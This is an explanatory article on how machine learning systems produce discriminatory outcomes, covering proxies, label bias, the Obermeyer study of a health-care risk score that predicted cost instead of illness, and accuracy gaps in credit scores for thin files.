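# Sources of discriminatory outcomes in machine learning systems

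## What a discriminatory outcome is and the main accounts of its causes

A machine learning system is a computer program that uses patterns in records of old cases to make predictions about new ones. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use such systems to help decide whom to lend to, interview, treat or investigate. One social group can fare worse than another under such a system even if nobody intended it and the program never receives anyone's race, sex, age or disability as an input. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have offered competing explanations, and therefore disagree about what would have to change.

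Evolv, a company serving employers with rapid staff turnover, built a tool to predict which workers would soon leave. The company found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Racial groups in the United States often live in different neighbourhoods, so an employer that prefers applicants who live nearby may turn away one group far more often than another, even if it doesn't use data on race. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described the case to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work. Evolv knew that distance was connected to race and removed it from its calculations, but other companies kept using it.

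### How a predictive model is built

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay, using records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the information the model takes as input (income, occupation, existing debts), and a target or label, which is the recorded quantity the model has to predict (here, whether the borrower defaulted). People choose both the features and the target. The records do not measure creditworthiness directly, so the lender uses recorded default as a proxy for it.

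Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, go through a loan system of this kind step by step. With 1,000 records, the developers might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions miss the recorded labels by as little as possible, as measured by a formula the developers also choose. The finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The lender then sets a threshold, and the system flags applicants who score above it as likely defaulters. A loan officer sees a number or a category on a screen and approves the loan, refuses it or asks for more papers. The people who now apply may not resemble the people in the old records.

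Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups, and knows who defaulted. Each prediction then falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (true positives) | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positives) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negatives) | 80 | 60 |
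| Not flagged, and repaid (true negatives) | 720 | 540 |
| Base rate | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 160 of 700 = 23% |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 160 of 400 = 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group who have the predicted outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome who are wrongly flagged, which here means the share of borrowers who repaid but were flagged. The false discovery rate counts the same errors but divides them by the number of people the system flagged. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The lender's model is calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of flagged borrowers and 10% of unflagged borrowers defaulted.

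In the table, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but borrowers who repaid were more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belonged to group B. The lender can therefore argue that the model treats the groups equally, while a group B borrower who repaid can argue that it treats group B worse. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Base rates can also reflect lenders' decisions. If lenders charged group B more interest in the past, the higher interest may have caused some of its additional defaults.

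### From a disparity to discrimination

The gap between 10% and 23% is a disparity, a measured difference between groups. An outcome is discriminatory when members of a social group get a worse result and the decision's purpose does not justify it. A disparity is evidence of discrimination but does not prove it. A model that predicts breast cancer will flag many more women than men, and nobody would want that corrected. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, reserves "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and uses "differentiation" for neutral ones. Establishing that a disparity is discriminatory requires knowing what the decision is for, what the disadvantaged people lose by it, and whether another procedure would have served the purpose as well while harming them less.

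The law restricts unequal treatment only when it is based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system can sort people into new classes that match none of these. Such sorting can still be unfair, for example if it deepens social inequality, but most anti-discrimination statutes do not cover it.

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. In employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a disparate impact case traditionally has three steps. First, the worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice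 is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Removing race from an employer's data addresses the most obvious kind of disparate treatment but does not address disparate impact.

In 2026 the US federal government largely turned away from disparate impact. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact provisions in July (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department issued a final rule eliminating its own (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). According to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the Justice Department had concluded in June that even under Title VII, disparate impact liability covers only practices that reflect a significant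 likelihood of intentional discrimination. The European Union kept the AI Act's duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, but delayed their start to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

### Proxies, and why deletion does not work

Distance from work is a proxy, i.e. a feature or target that carries information about something else. Targets are usually proxies by design, since the recorded quantity stands in for what the user wants to know. The problem with features is that they can carry information nobody meant to include. If home address, first job, school and shopping habits each differ a little between two groups, a model that takes all of them as input has considerable information about group membership, even though no single feature reveals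 it. The model will learn to use that information wherever it helps to reproduce the labels.

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict patients' recorded race or ethnicity from four measurements that are not obvious indicators of race: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation. They took patients from a database of US intensive care units and matched those from different groups by age, gender, admission diagnosis and disease severity score, to prevent the models from exploiting differences in age or illness. The largest comparison included 844 Black and 844 White patients.

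Their best-known figure is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74 for distinguishing Black from White patients. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was also 0.74 for Hispanic and Black patients, and 0.67 for Hispanic and White patients. When the researchers matched Black and White patients on exact age, it was 0.78.

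Part of the explanation is the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin and is affected by skin colour. In the Black and White cohort, the typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while measurements taken inside an artery gave 97.6% and 97.4%. Models that used oximeter values, heart rate and breathing rate reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when arterial values replaced the oximeter's. But when Velichkovska and colleagues kept only the invasively measured values, the AUC was still 0.64, and they could not say where the remaining information came from.

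These results are modest. An AUC of 0.74 leaves many patients misclassified, the matched groups were small, and among patients with heart failure the best model did hardly better than chance. The study also doesn't show that any hospital's model uses the information to anyone's harm. It does show that the information is available to a model and that a developer cannot remove it, because no one would build an intensive care model without vital signs. The researchers suggest instead recording race and ethnicity and using them to check a model's results for each group. An organisation that has discarded these data cannot easily run that check.

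Developers must decide whether to use each feature that correlates with group membership. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes worrying, or at which the feature is relevant enough to be acceptable anyway.

### Three accounts of where the fault enters

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early and influential account, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. This excludes random errors and systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly. They divide the causes into three types. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system, and designers can introduce it unknowingly. Technical bias comes from technical limitations or technical decisions. For instance, a flight reservation screen has room for only a few flights, so the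 ranking rule determines which airlines appear on later screens, which fewer people reach. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around the system differ from what the designers assumed, as when a bank puts a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

Emergent bias was the most original of these ideas. It means that a program can be unobjectionable at release and biased years later with no change to its code. But Friedman and Nissenbaum were mostly thinking of programs whose rules people had written, and their account explains little about how a program can come to apply an unfair rule that no one wrote.

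Barocas and Selbst (2016) filled this gap in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They followed the process of learning from examples and found five places where discrimination can enter unintentionally.

Discrimination can enter a system first through the definition of the target. An employer that wants "good" employees has to define "good" in measurable terms, and might choose being rarely late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if workers with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further out, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often, and the model will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. Discrimination can also enter through the labelling of examples. In the 1980s a British medical school developed a program to sort applications and based it on its own past admissions decisions. Those decisions had apparently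 been biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

Data collection is another route to discriminatory outcomes. If a firm employs few older people, and the ones who excel have different credentials from their younger colleagues, a model trained on the firm's data will mostly learn to look for the credentials of the young. Feature selection causes harm when the available details are too coarse. A university's reputation may be a poor guide to an applicant's skills, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities less often, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook capable people in those groups. Finer details cost money to obtain, whereas the name of a university is free. The fifth route is a proxy, such as distance from work, that predicts what the employer wants to know but also tracks group membership.

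(Barocas and Selbst also discuss masking, the deliberate use of such proxies to hide prejudice. They thought it the lesser worry, since intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an expensive disguise.)

Their testimony to the EEOC divides the causes on this list into two groups, and that division matters more than the list itself. Some models discriminate because they are "not good enough". Their labels are tainted or their examples too few, and better data would help, at least in principle. Others discriminate because they are "too good". A proxy such as distance makes the model more accurate by reflecting the unequal distribution of homes, schooling or money. Disparate impact law is poorly suited to this second group, because an employer can defend a model by showing that it accurately predicts a job-related trait.

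Whether a "too good" model is discriminatory depends on what anti-discrimination law is for, and Barocas and Selbst describe two rival theories. On the anticlassification view, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by protected group, so an accurate model without race among its inputs is not discriminatory. On the antisubordination view, the law should stop practices that hold a disadvantaged group down, and accuracy does not excuse a model that does this. Better data cannot settle which view is right, so Barocas and Selbst call for re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

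Suresh and Guttag criticize the phrase "biased data" because it covers different problems that need different fixes. In one of their examples, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model was trained on too few women, so it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it. In the other, a colleague's model for choosing laboratory technicians rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds records of women, but nothing changes because the model learns from ratings by people who marked women down, and each new record includes another such rating.

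"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" distinguishes seven sources of harm, in the order they arise as a system is developed. Historical bias arises when the data describe the world accurately but a model faithful to them still does harm, for example because texts associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Representation bias arises when the data include too few people from some group for the model to work well on them. In ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what matters, or a worse one for some groups than for others, as when a firm counts mistakes more strictly at one factory than at the rest.

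The other sources arise after data collection. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit a single model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, a phrase that looks aggressive in most Twitter posts may be a line from a local rapper when young people in Chicago post it. Learning bias arises when a modelling choice widens differences in performance. For example, shrinking a model to save memory can preserve common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not resemble the people the system will be used on. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test photographs, so commercial face analysis tools could perform badly on them and still score well overall. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than what its developers built and tested it for, such as setting the length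 of a prison sentence with a score meant to predict reoffending.

Suresh and Guttag's account adds to Barocas and Selbst's mostly at the later stages of training, testing and use, and it is more useful for choosing a remedy. It describes the whole process as a chain of functions. A function *s* draws a sample of people from the population; *r* and *t* turn their underlying qualities into recorded features and labels; *f* is the rule that the model learns; *k* computes the test results; and *h* is whatever turns a prediction into a decision, often a person. Collecting more records changes only *s*, which was the right repair for the heart attack model. The fault in the hiring model was in *t*, so a different way of rating technicians was needed. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the sources overlap in practice, and a group that is rare in the training data also tends to suffer most from learning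 bias.

### Explanations that do not depend on a faulty dataset

All three accounts recognize that harm can occur without bad data. But describing the process as a chain of stages encourages people to look for the stage that went wrong, which is the wrong approach for some disparities. Three further explanations address those disparities.

One proposed cause is social complexity. A model's output passes through institutions, markets and human habits before it becomes an outcome, and a disparity can arise from the way these interact even when each part works as intended. An official may follow a high score for some people and override it for others. People who expect a refusal may stop applying, and then be missing from the next round of data. Critics count treating the model as the whole system among the "abstraction traps" of technical work on fairness. Because any bad result can be blamed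 on social complexity, the explanation needs specific evidence. The disparity should be absent or much smaller when researchers test the model alone on held-back records, and should appear or grow once people act on its output. The evidence is stronger if the disparity also changes with the surroundings while the model stays the same, for example between two offices that run identical software. If the full disparity already appears when the model is tested alone, social complexity may explain how it arose in the world, but is not needed to explain how it got from the model to the outcome.

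A value conflict arises when two aims that people have reason to hold cannot both be fully met. Suresh and Guttag mention a policing tool for which the police may want few false negatives, so that they don't miss dangerous people, while residents may want few false positives, so that the police leave harmless people alone. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Even with perfect records of the past, people would still have to choose between these aims. But developers may also claim a value conflict when the model is merely poor. If anybody can find an alternative that does better on one aim and no worse on the other, the disparity is at least partly a result of design, and a court applying the traditional disparate impact test would want to hear about that alternative. A value conflict is at work when competent attempts to find such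 an alternative have failed, every remaining gain on one measure worsens the other, and real people on both sides have good reasons for their aims.

An undisclosed trade-off is a design or operating choice that brings some benefit but disadvantages a group, and that is disclosed neither to the people affected nor to those who oversee the system. The use of differentially private training, which Suresh and Guttag describe, could easily become one. This method limits how much a model can reveal about any single person in its training data, partly by reducing the influence of unusual records, which makes the model less accurate for under-represented people. A developer may have good reasons to accept that loss of accuracy, but publishing only the model's overall accuracy would hide it. For example, a model that is right for 96% of a majority that makes up 95% of users, and for only 70% of everyone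 else, has an overall accuracy of 94.7%.

Statistics alone cannot establish this explanation, because the same disparity would result if the developers had never checked for it. Establishing it requires documents that predate the organisation's statements to the public or its overseers, such as internal test results broken down by group, minutes of the meeting that set the threshold, or a record of a rejected alternative and its drawbacks. Such documents do not prove disparate treatment, because the people who made the choice may have accepted harm to a group without wanting it. Evolv faced this kind of choice over distance from work, a good predictor that it gave up because of the people it might have excluded.

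## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Evolv could drop distance from work because it was one feature among many, but a model's target is harder to replace. The whole model is trained to predict the target, including any error in it that affects one group more than another. The best-documented case is from US health care.

### What the score was for

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the US each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these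 tools at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, whereas outsiders can usually see only the scores.

The software used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and this prediction was the risk score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit.

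This procedure assumes that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care, and that the patients who will cost the most are the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second assumption.

### Right about cost, wrong about illness

Their main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured and all in primary care at the hospital between 2013 and 2015. The test was a form of calibration:

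E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

R is the risk score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, Y is an outcome in the year the score was meant to predict, and E is the average. The equation holds if White and Black patients with the same score have the same average Y. A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another, so the researchers ran it for both illness and cost.

The score was a poor measure of illness because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which implies a 30% difference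 in mortality based on earlier research.

To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap. They swapped White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps use conditions recorded in the same year that the score was supposed to predict.

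The score selected Black patients less often than their illness warranted, but comparing selection rates between groups would have missed this. Black patients supplied 11.9% of the yearly records in the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the score appeared to favour them. However, they were also much sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

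Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar health-care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluation based only on cost would have found the score slightly too low for Black patients at these points, but otherwise sound.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. It was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

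Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine how much each possible cause contributed to the spending gap. Insurance does not cover bus fare to the clinic or wages lost during a visit, and to the extent that Black patients are poorer, they face these barriers more often. Race may also affect spending directly, through Black patients' distrust of the health system or doctors' perceptions of them. In a randomised trial that the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

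In an invented example, two patients have the same four chronic conditions. The first lives near a clinic, sees specialists regularly and had $12,000 in medical costs last year. The second loses a day's pay for every appointment, skips many of them and had $9,000 in costs. Suppose the model has learned to predict next year's cost as $1,500 per condition plus half of last year's spending.

| | First patient | Second patient |
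|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending last year | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Predicted cost | $6,000 + $6,000 = $12,000 | $6,000 + $4,500 = $10,500 |
| Put forward if the threshold is $11,000 | Yes | No |

If the patients' care then costs exactly $12,000 and $10,500, the model has predicted cost without error. Yet the second patient would need a fifth chronic condition to get the same score as the first. If patients like the second are more often Black, Black patients will on average be sicker than White patients with the same score, even though the formula does not include race.

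### Changing only the target

To test whether the score misjudged illness because it predicted cost, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained all three in the same way, without using race, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

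| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Only the target changed from model to model, so a shortage of Black patients in the data, a missing feature or a poor training method cannot explain the difference. This is much stronger evidence of cause than researchers usually have about a commercial product, although it comes from the researchers' own models.

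After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. On one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the prediction target from future cost to an index of cost and health, keeping the same sample, features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

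The manufacturer's choice of total cost as the target was common. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The total cost model finds more of the expensive patients, but care management saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore the more relevant measure for a hospital that wants to prevent crises. The model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the total cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%) and also selected more Black patients, so the choice of total cost can't be justified as a trade-off between saving money and treating patients fairly. Hospitals do face a trade-off between targeting avoidable cost and targeting illness, since the model that finds the most illness captures less of the avoidable cost.

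Doctors did little to correct the racial disparity in the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The disparity was therefore already in the score before doctors acted on it, so social complexity helps explain the spending gap but not how scores led to enrolment.

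### Why more data and more features may not help

As with Suresh and Guttag's hiring model, the fault is in the labels, so collecting more records would not remove it. More records would let the model estimate the costs of patients like the two in the example more precisely, but the second patient would still fall below the threshold.

Adding features seems safer, since a model can learn to ignore any that do not help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this reasoning can fail when the target is a biased proxy, be it spending for illness or arrests for crime. Let Y be the true outcome, such as illness, and let X be the features that the model already uses. C is the prediction of the proxy after the developer adds another feature. The change in the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, can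 be written as:

E[Var(C | X)] − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

The first term, which is never negative, measures how far the new feature spreads out the predictions for people who were alike on all the old features. The second term measures whether people whose predictions rise are actually sicker than those whose predictions fall. If the changes in prediction are unrelated to illness, or go the wrong way, the second term cannot offset the first, and the predictions of illness get worse. They can get worse even if the changes weakly match differences in illness. Meanwhile, the predictions of cost improve, and the developer's tests measure only cost.

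In the example, two equally ill patients get different predictions because their past spending differs. Suppose the developer removes past spending from the model's inputs, and half of all patients with four conditions resemble the first patient and half the second. The model will now predict $11,250 for both, which is $750 too low for one and $750 too high for the other. It predicts cost less accurately, but it now ranks the two patients equally, in line with their illness, and both are above the threshold.

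Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, built to resemble the hospital's records without exposing any patient. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model chose had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients, whatever the number of places in the programme.

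The smaller model left out both past spending and demographic details, so the comparison does not show which did more damage. Race itself could have contributed, since a cost model that receives it can learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The result also does not mean that small models are better in general. More information generally helps if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise that is independent of the features. A developer can see in the data how a feature correlates with the proxy, but usually not how it correlates with the true outcome. Deciding whether to include the feature therefore requires an argument about how the records were produced.

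### Detecting a bad target in advance

The hospital study had detailed health records to check the cost score against. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a measure for comparing possible targets on a small sample before building the full model. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. It estimates how many records the network needs to learn the patterns in a group by tracking how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows. If the network needs very different numbers of records for Black and White patients with the same label, the label probably picks out different kinds of patients in each group.

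They tested the measure on 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, using the same three targets as the hospital study. Among patients designated high-risk by total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic to base 2, so this corresponds to a difference of nearly 40% in the estimated number of records. When chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed for all three targets, but least for chronic conditions.

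The study revisits a known case, so it adds little to the evidence that cost was a bad target, but it has practical use. Gulamali and colleagues point out that models for all three targets predict about equally well, so comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed the two biased ones. However, AEquity can only compare targets that someone has recorded. It does not establish why groups differ, and a small difference does not prove that a label measures illness correctly.

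### How far the finding reaches

The detailed evidence comes from one algorithm at one hospital. The manufacturer's replication covers a large national population, but only for the same product. Other models that predict cost do not necessarily produce the same gap. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own on patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. For the other model, both averages were 22.1.

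Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoided the problem partly because they do not use past costs, which would fit Zanger-Tishler's result. However, the company was testing its own product, and there is another possible explanation for its results. Black patients in the matched sample cost more than White patients ($978 a month versus $915), although they had almost the same number of conditions (9.4 versus 9.3). At least by this rough count, the sample lacked the spending gap that had distorted the hospital's score, so a model could have used past costs and still shown no bias against Black patients.

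The measure of illness is also limited, because a chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give the example of a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes. It would underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less often, whereas a survey that gives everyone a blood test can find the undiagnosed cases. If the hospital missed more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the 4.8 against 3.8 recorded conditions. A new score trained on recorded conditions would then also rank Black patients too low, though probably by less than the cost score did. The blood tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital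 study do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

Features can have the same defect. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), family history of disease was less completely recorded for Black participants, and a score that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under that score and 74.4% under one that included race. Adding race improved the predictions here but could make a cost model worse, because the effect depends on what is wrong with the records.

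Obermeyer and colleagues measured how ill patients were rather than how much they would have benefited from the programme. They adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. If some very ill patients already receive good care, or would not be helped by extra appointments, the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too.

### What has changed since

When the study appeared, PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* (2019) identified the seller as Optum, a health services company, and reported that the company was working with the researchers on a correction. The 84% reduction came from a test of a possible replacement. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

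New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* (2019), they told it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The federal health department, however, has since eliminated its disparate impact rules.

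Developers still build models that predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes one for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. To check for racial bias, the model's developers compared error rates between groups for visits to hospitals and emergency departments. For cost, they compared predicted with observed spending in each group, a check that the score in the 2019 study would very nearly have passed.

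## Credit scoring: thin data and the choice of model

Changing the prediction target removed most of the disparity in tests of the hospital score, but it is less promising for credit scores. Credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on a loan, which is close to what lenders want to know, but they are more accurate for some groups than for others.

Credit scores rely on credit reports, in which private companies called credit bureaus record a person's loans, credit cards and missed payments. Someone who has borrowed little, or only recently, has a "thin" file, which gives a lender less information to judge them by.

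### How an unbiased score leads to refusals

Suppose a lender sees a score s = θ + u, where θ is the applicant's true ability to repay and u is an error that averages zero in every group. The lender should still not take the score at face value, because an unusually high score is often partly luck. It does better to combine the score with what it knows about applicants in general. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, give a formula for the best estimate, which for a single score is:

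x = (h·s + h₀·μ) / (h + h₀)

Here μ is the average ability of applicants, h is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its error), and h₀ is one divided by the variance of ability among applicants. A noisier score has a smaller h, which moves the estimate closer to μ.

In a hypothetical example, ability has a mean of 600 points and a standard deviation of 60 among both people with long files and people with short ones. The lender approves anyone whose estimated ability is at least 660. The score's error has a standard deviation of 30 points for long files and 60 for short ones. Two applicants each have a true ability of 700, and the score happens to be exactly right for both.

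| | Long file | Short file |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 700 | 700 |
| Weight on the score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lender's estimate | 680 | 650 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |
| Score needed for approval | 675 | 720 |
| Share of group with true ability above 660 | 16% | 16% |
| Share of group approved | 13% | 8% |

The lender's estimates are calibrated, since applicants rated 650 have an average ability of 650 whichever kind of file they have. A check for average bias would therefore show no problem. But people with short files are just as able to repay and much less likely to get a loan.

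Noise lowers the short-file group's approval rate here because the threshold is above the average. If the lender approved everyone above 540, an applicant with a true ability of 500 could get a loan with a short file, because the estimate would rise to 550, but not with a long file, because the estimate would be only 520. A less accurate score therefore lowers a group's approval rate most when lenders are selective.

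### The accuracy gap in US mortgages

To measure the gap, Blattner and Nelson obtained credit reports for 2009 to 2017 on 50 million anonymised consumers from TransUnion, a large US credit bureau, and linked them to property records and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income. Both measures contain errors but correlated highly with what borrowers had reported about themselves.

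A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at the applicants' other debts, since nearly everyone refused a mortgage had a credit card, a car loan or a home-equity loan. They counted as defaulters people who fell at least 90 days behind on one of these within two years. By this measure, the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

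The model could cause the gap. A single formula might miss patterns specific to one group, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, or it might fit the majority group best because most of the records come from that group. To test these possibilities, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. They tried a separate model for each group, then a single model with the records reweighted so that the groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much, whether they used a simple statistical method or more complex machine learning.

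The contents of the files explained more of the accuracy gap. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The AUC was also lower for people with a serious default in their past (0.72) than for those with no default (0.82), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a serious default. Blattner and Nelson sorted the applicants into nine kinds of file and estimated, in what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap.

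The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Minority and low-income borrowers use payday lenders, which often do not report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not reduce the gap. The gap may instead arise because these groups have less stable incomes, so a first default depends more on events that could not be predicted from any credit report. The evidence for this is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, longer files would not close the gap completely.

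To estimate how much the gap harms applicants, Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of a mortgage lender based on the formula above, adding a second signal for everything the lender knows besides the score. They also needed to know the default risk of borrowers whom lenders only just approve. They estimated it from defaults on the extra loans that banks make shortly before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer neighbourhoods. The risk was similar for minority borrowers (6.9%) and others (6.3%), so they found no sign that lenders were deliberately holding minority applicants to a stricter standard.

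In this model, the standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Giving both groups equally precise scores raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants, more precise scores raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because they also exposed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including normally distributed errors and perfect competition between lenders.

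A refusal also keeps the applicant's file thin, so the next score is likely to be imprecise too. A better algorithm cannot break this feedback loop by itself, because the missing history is not in the data.

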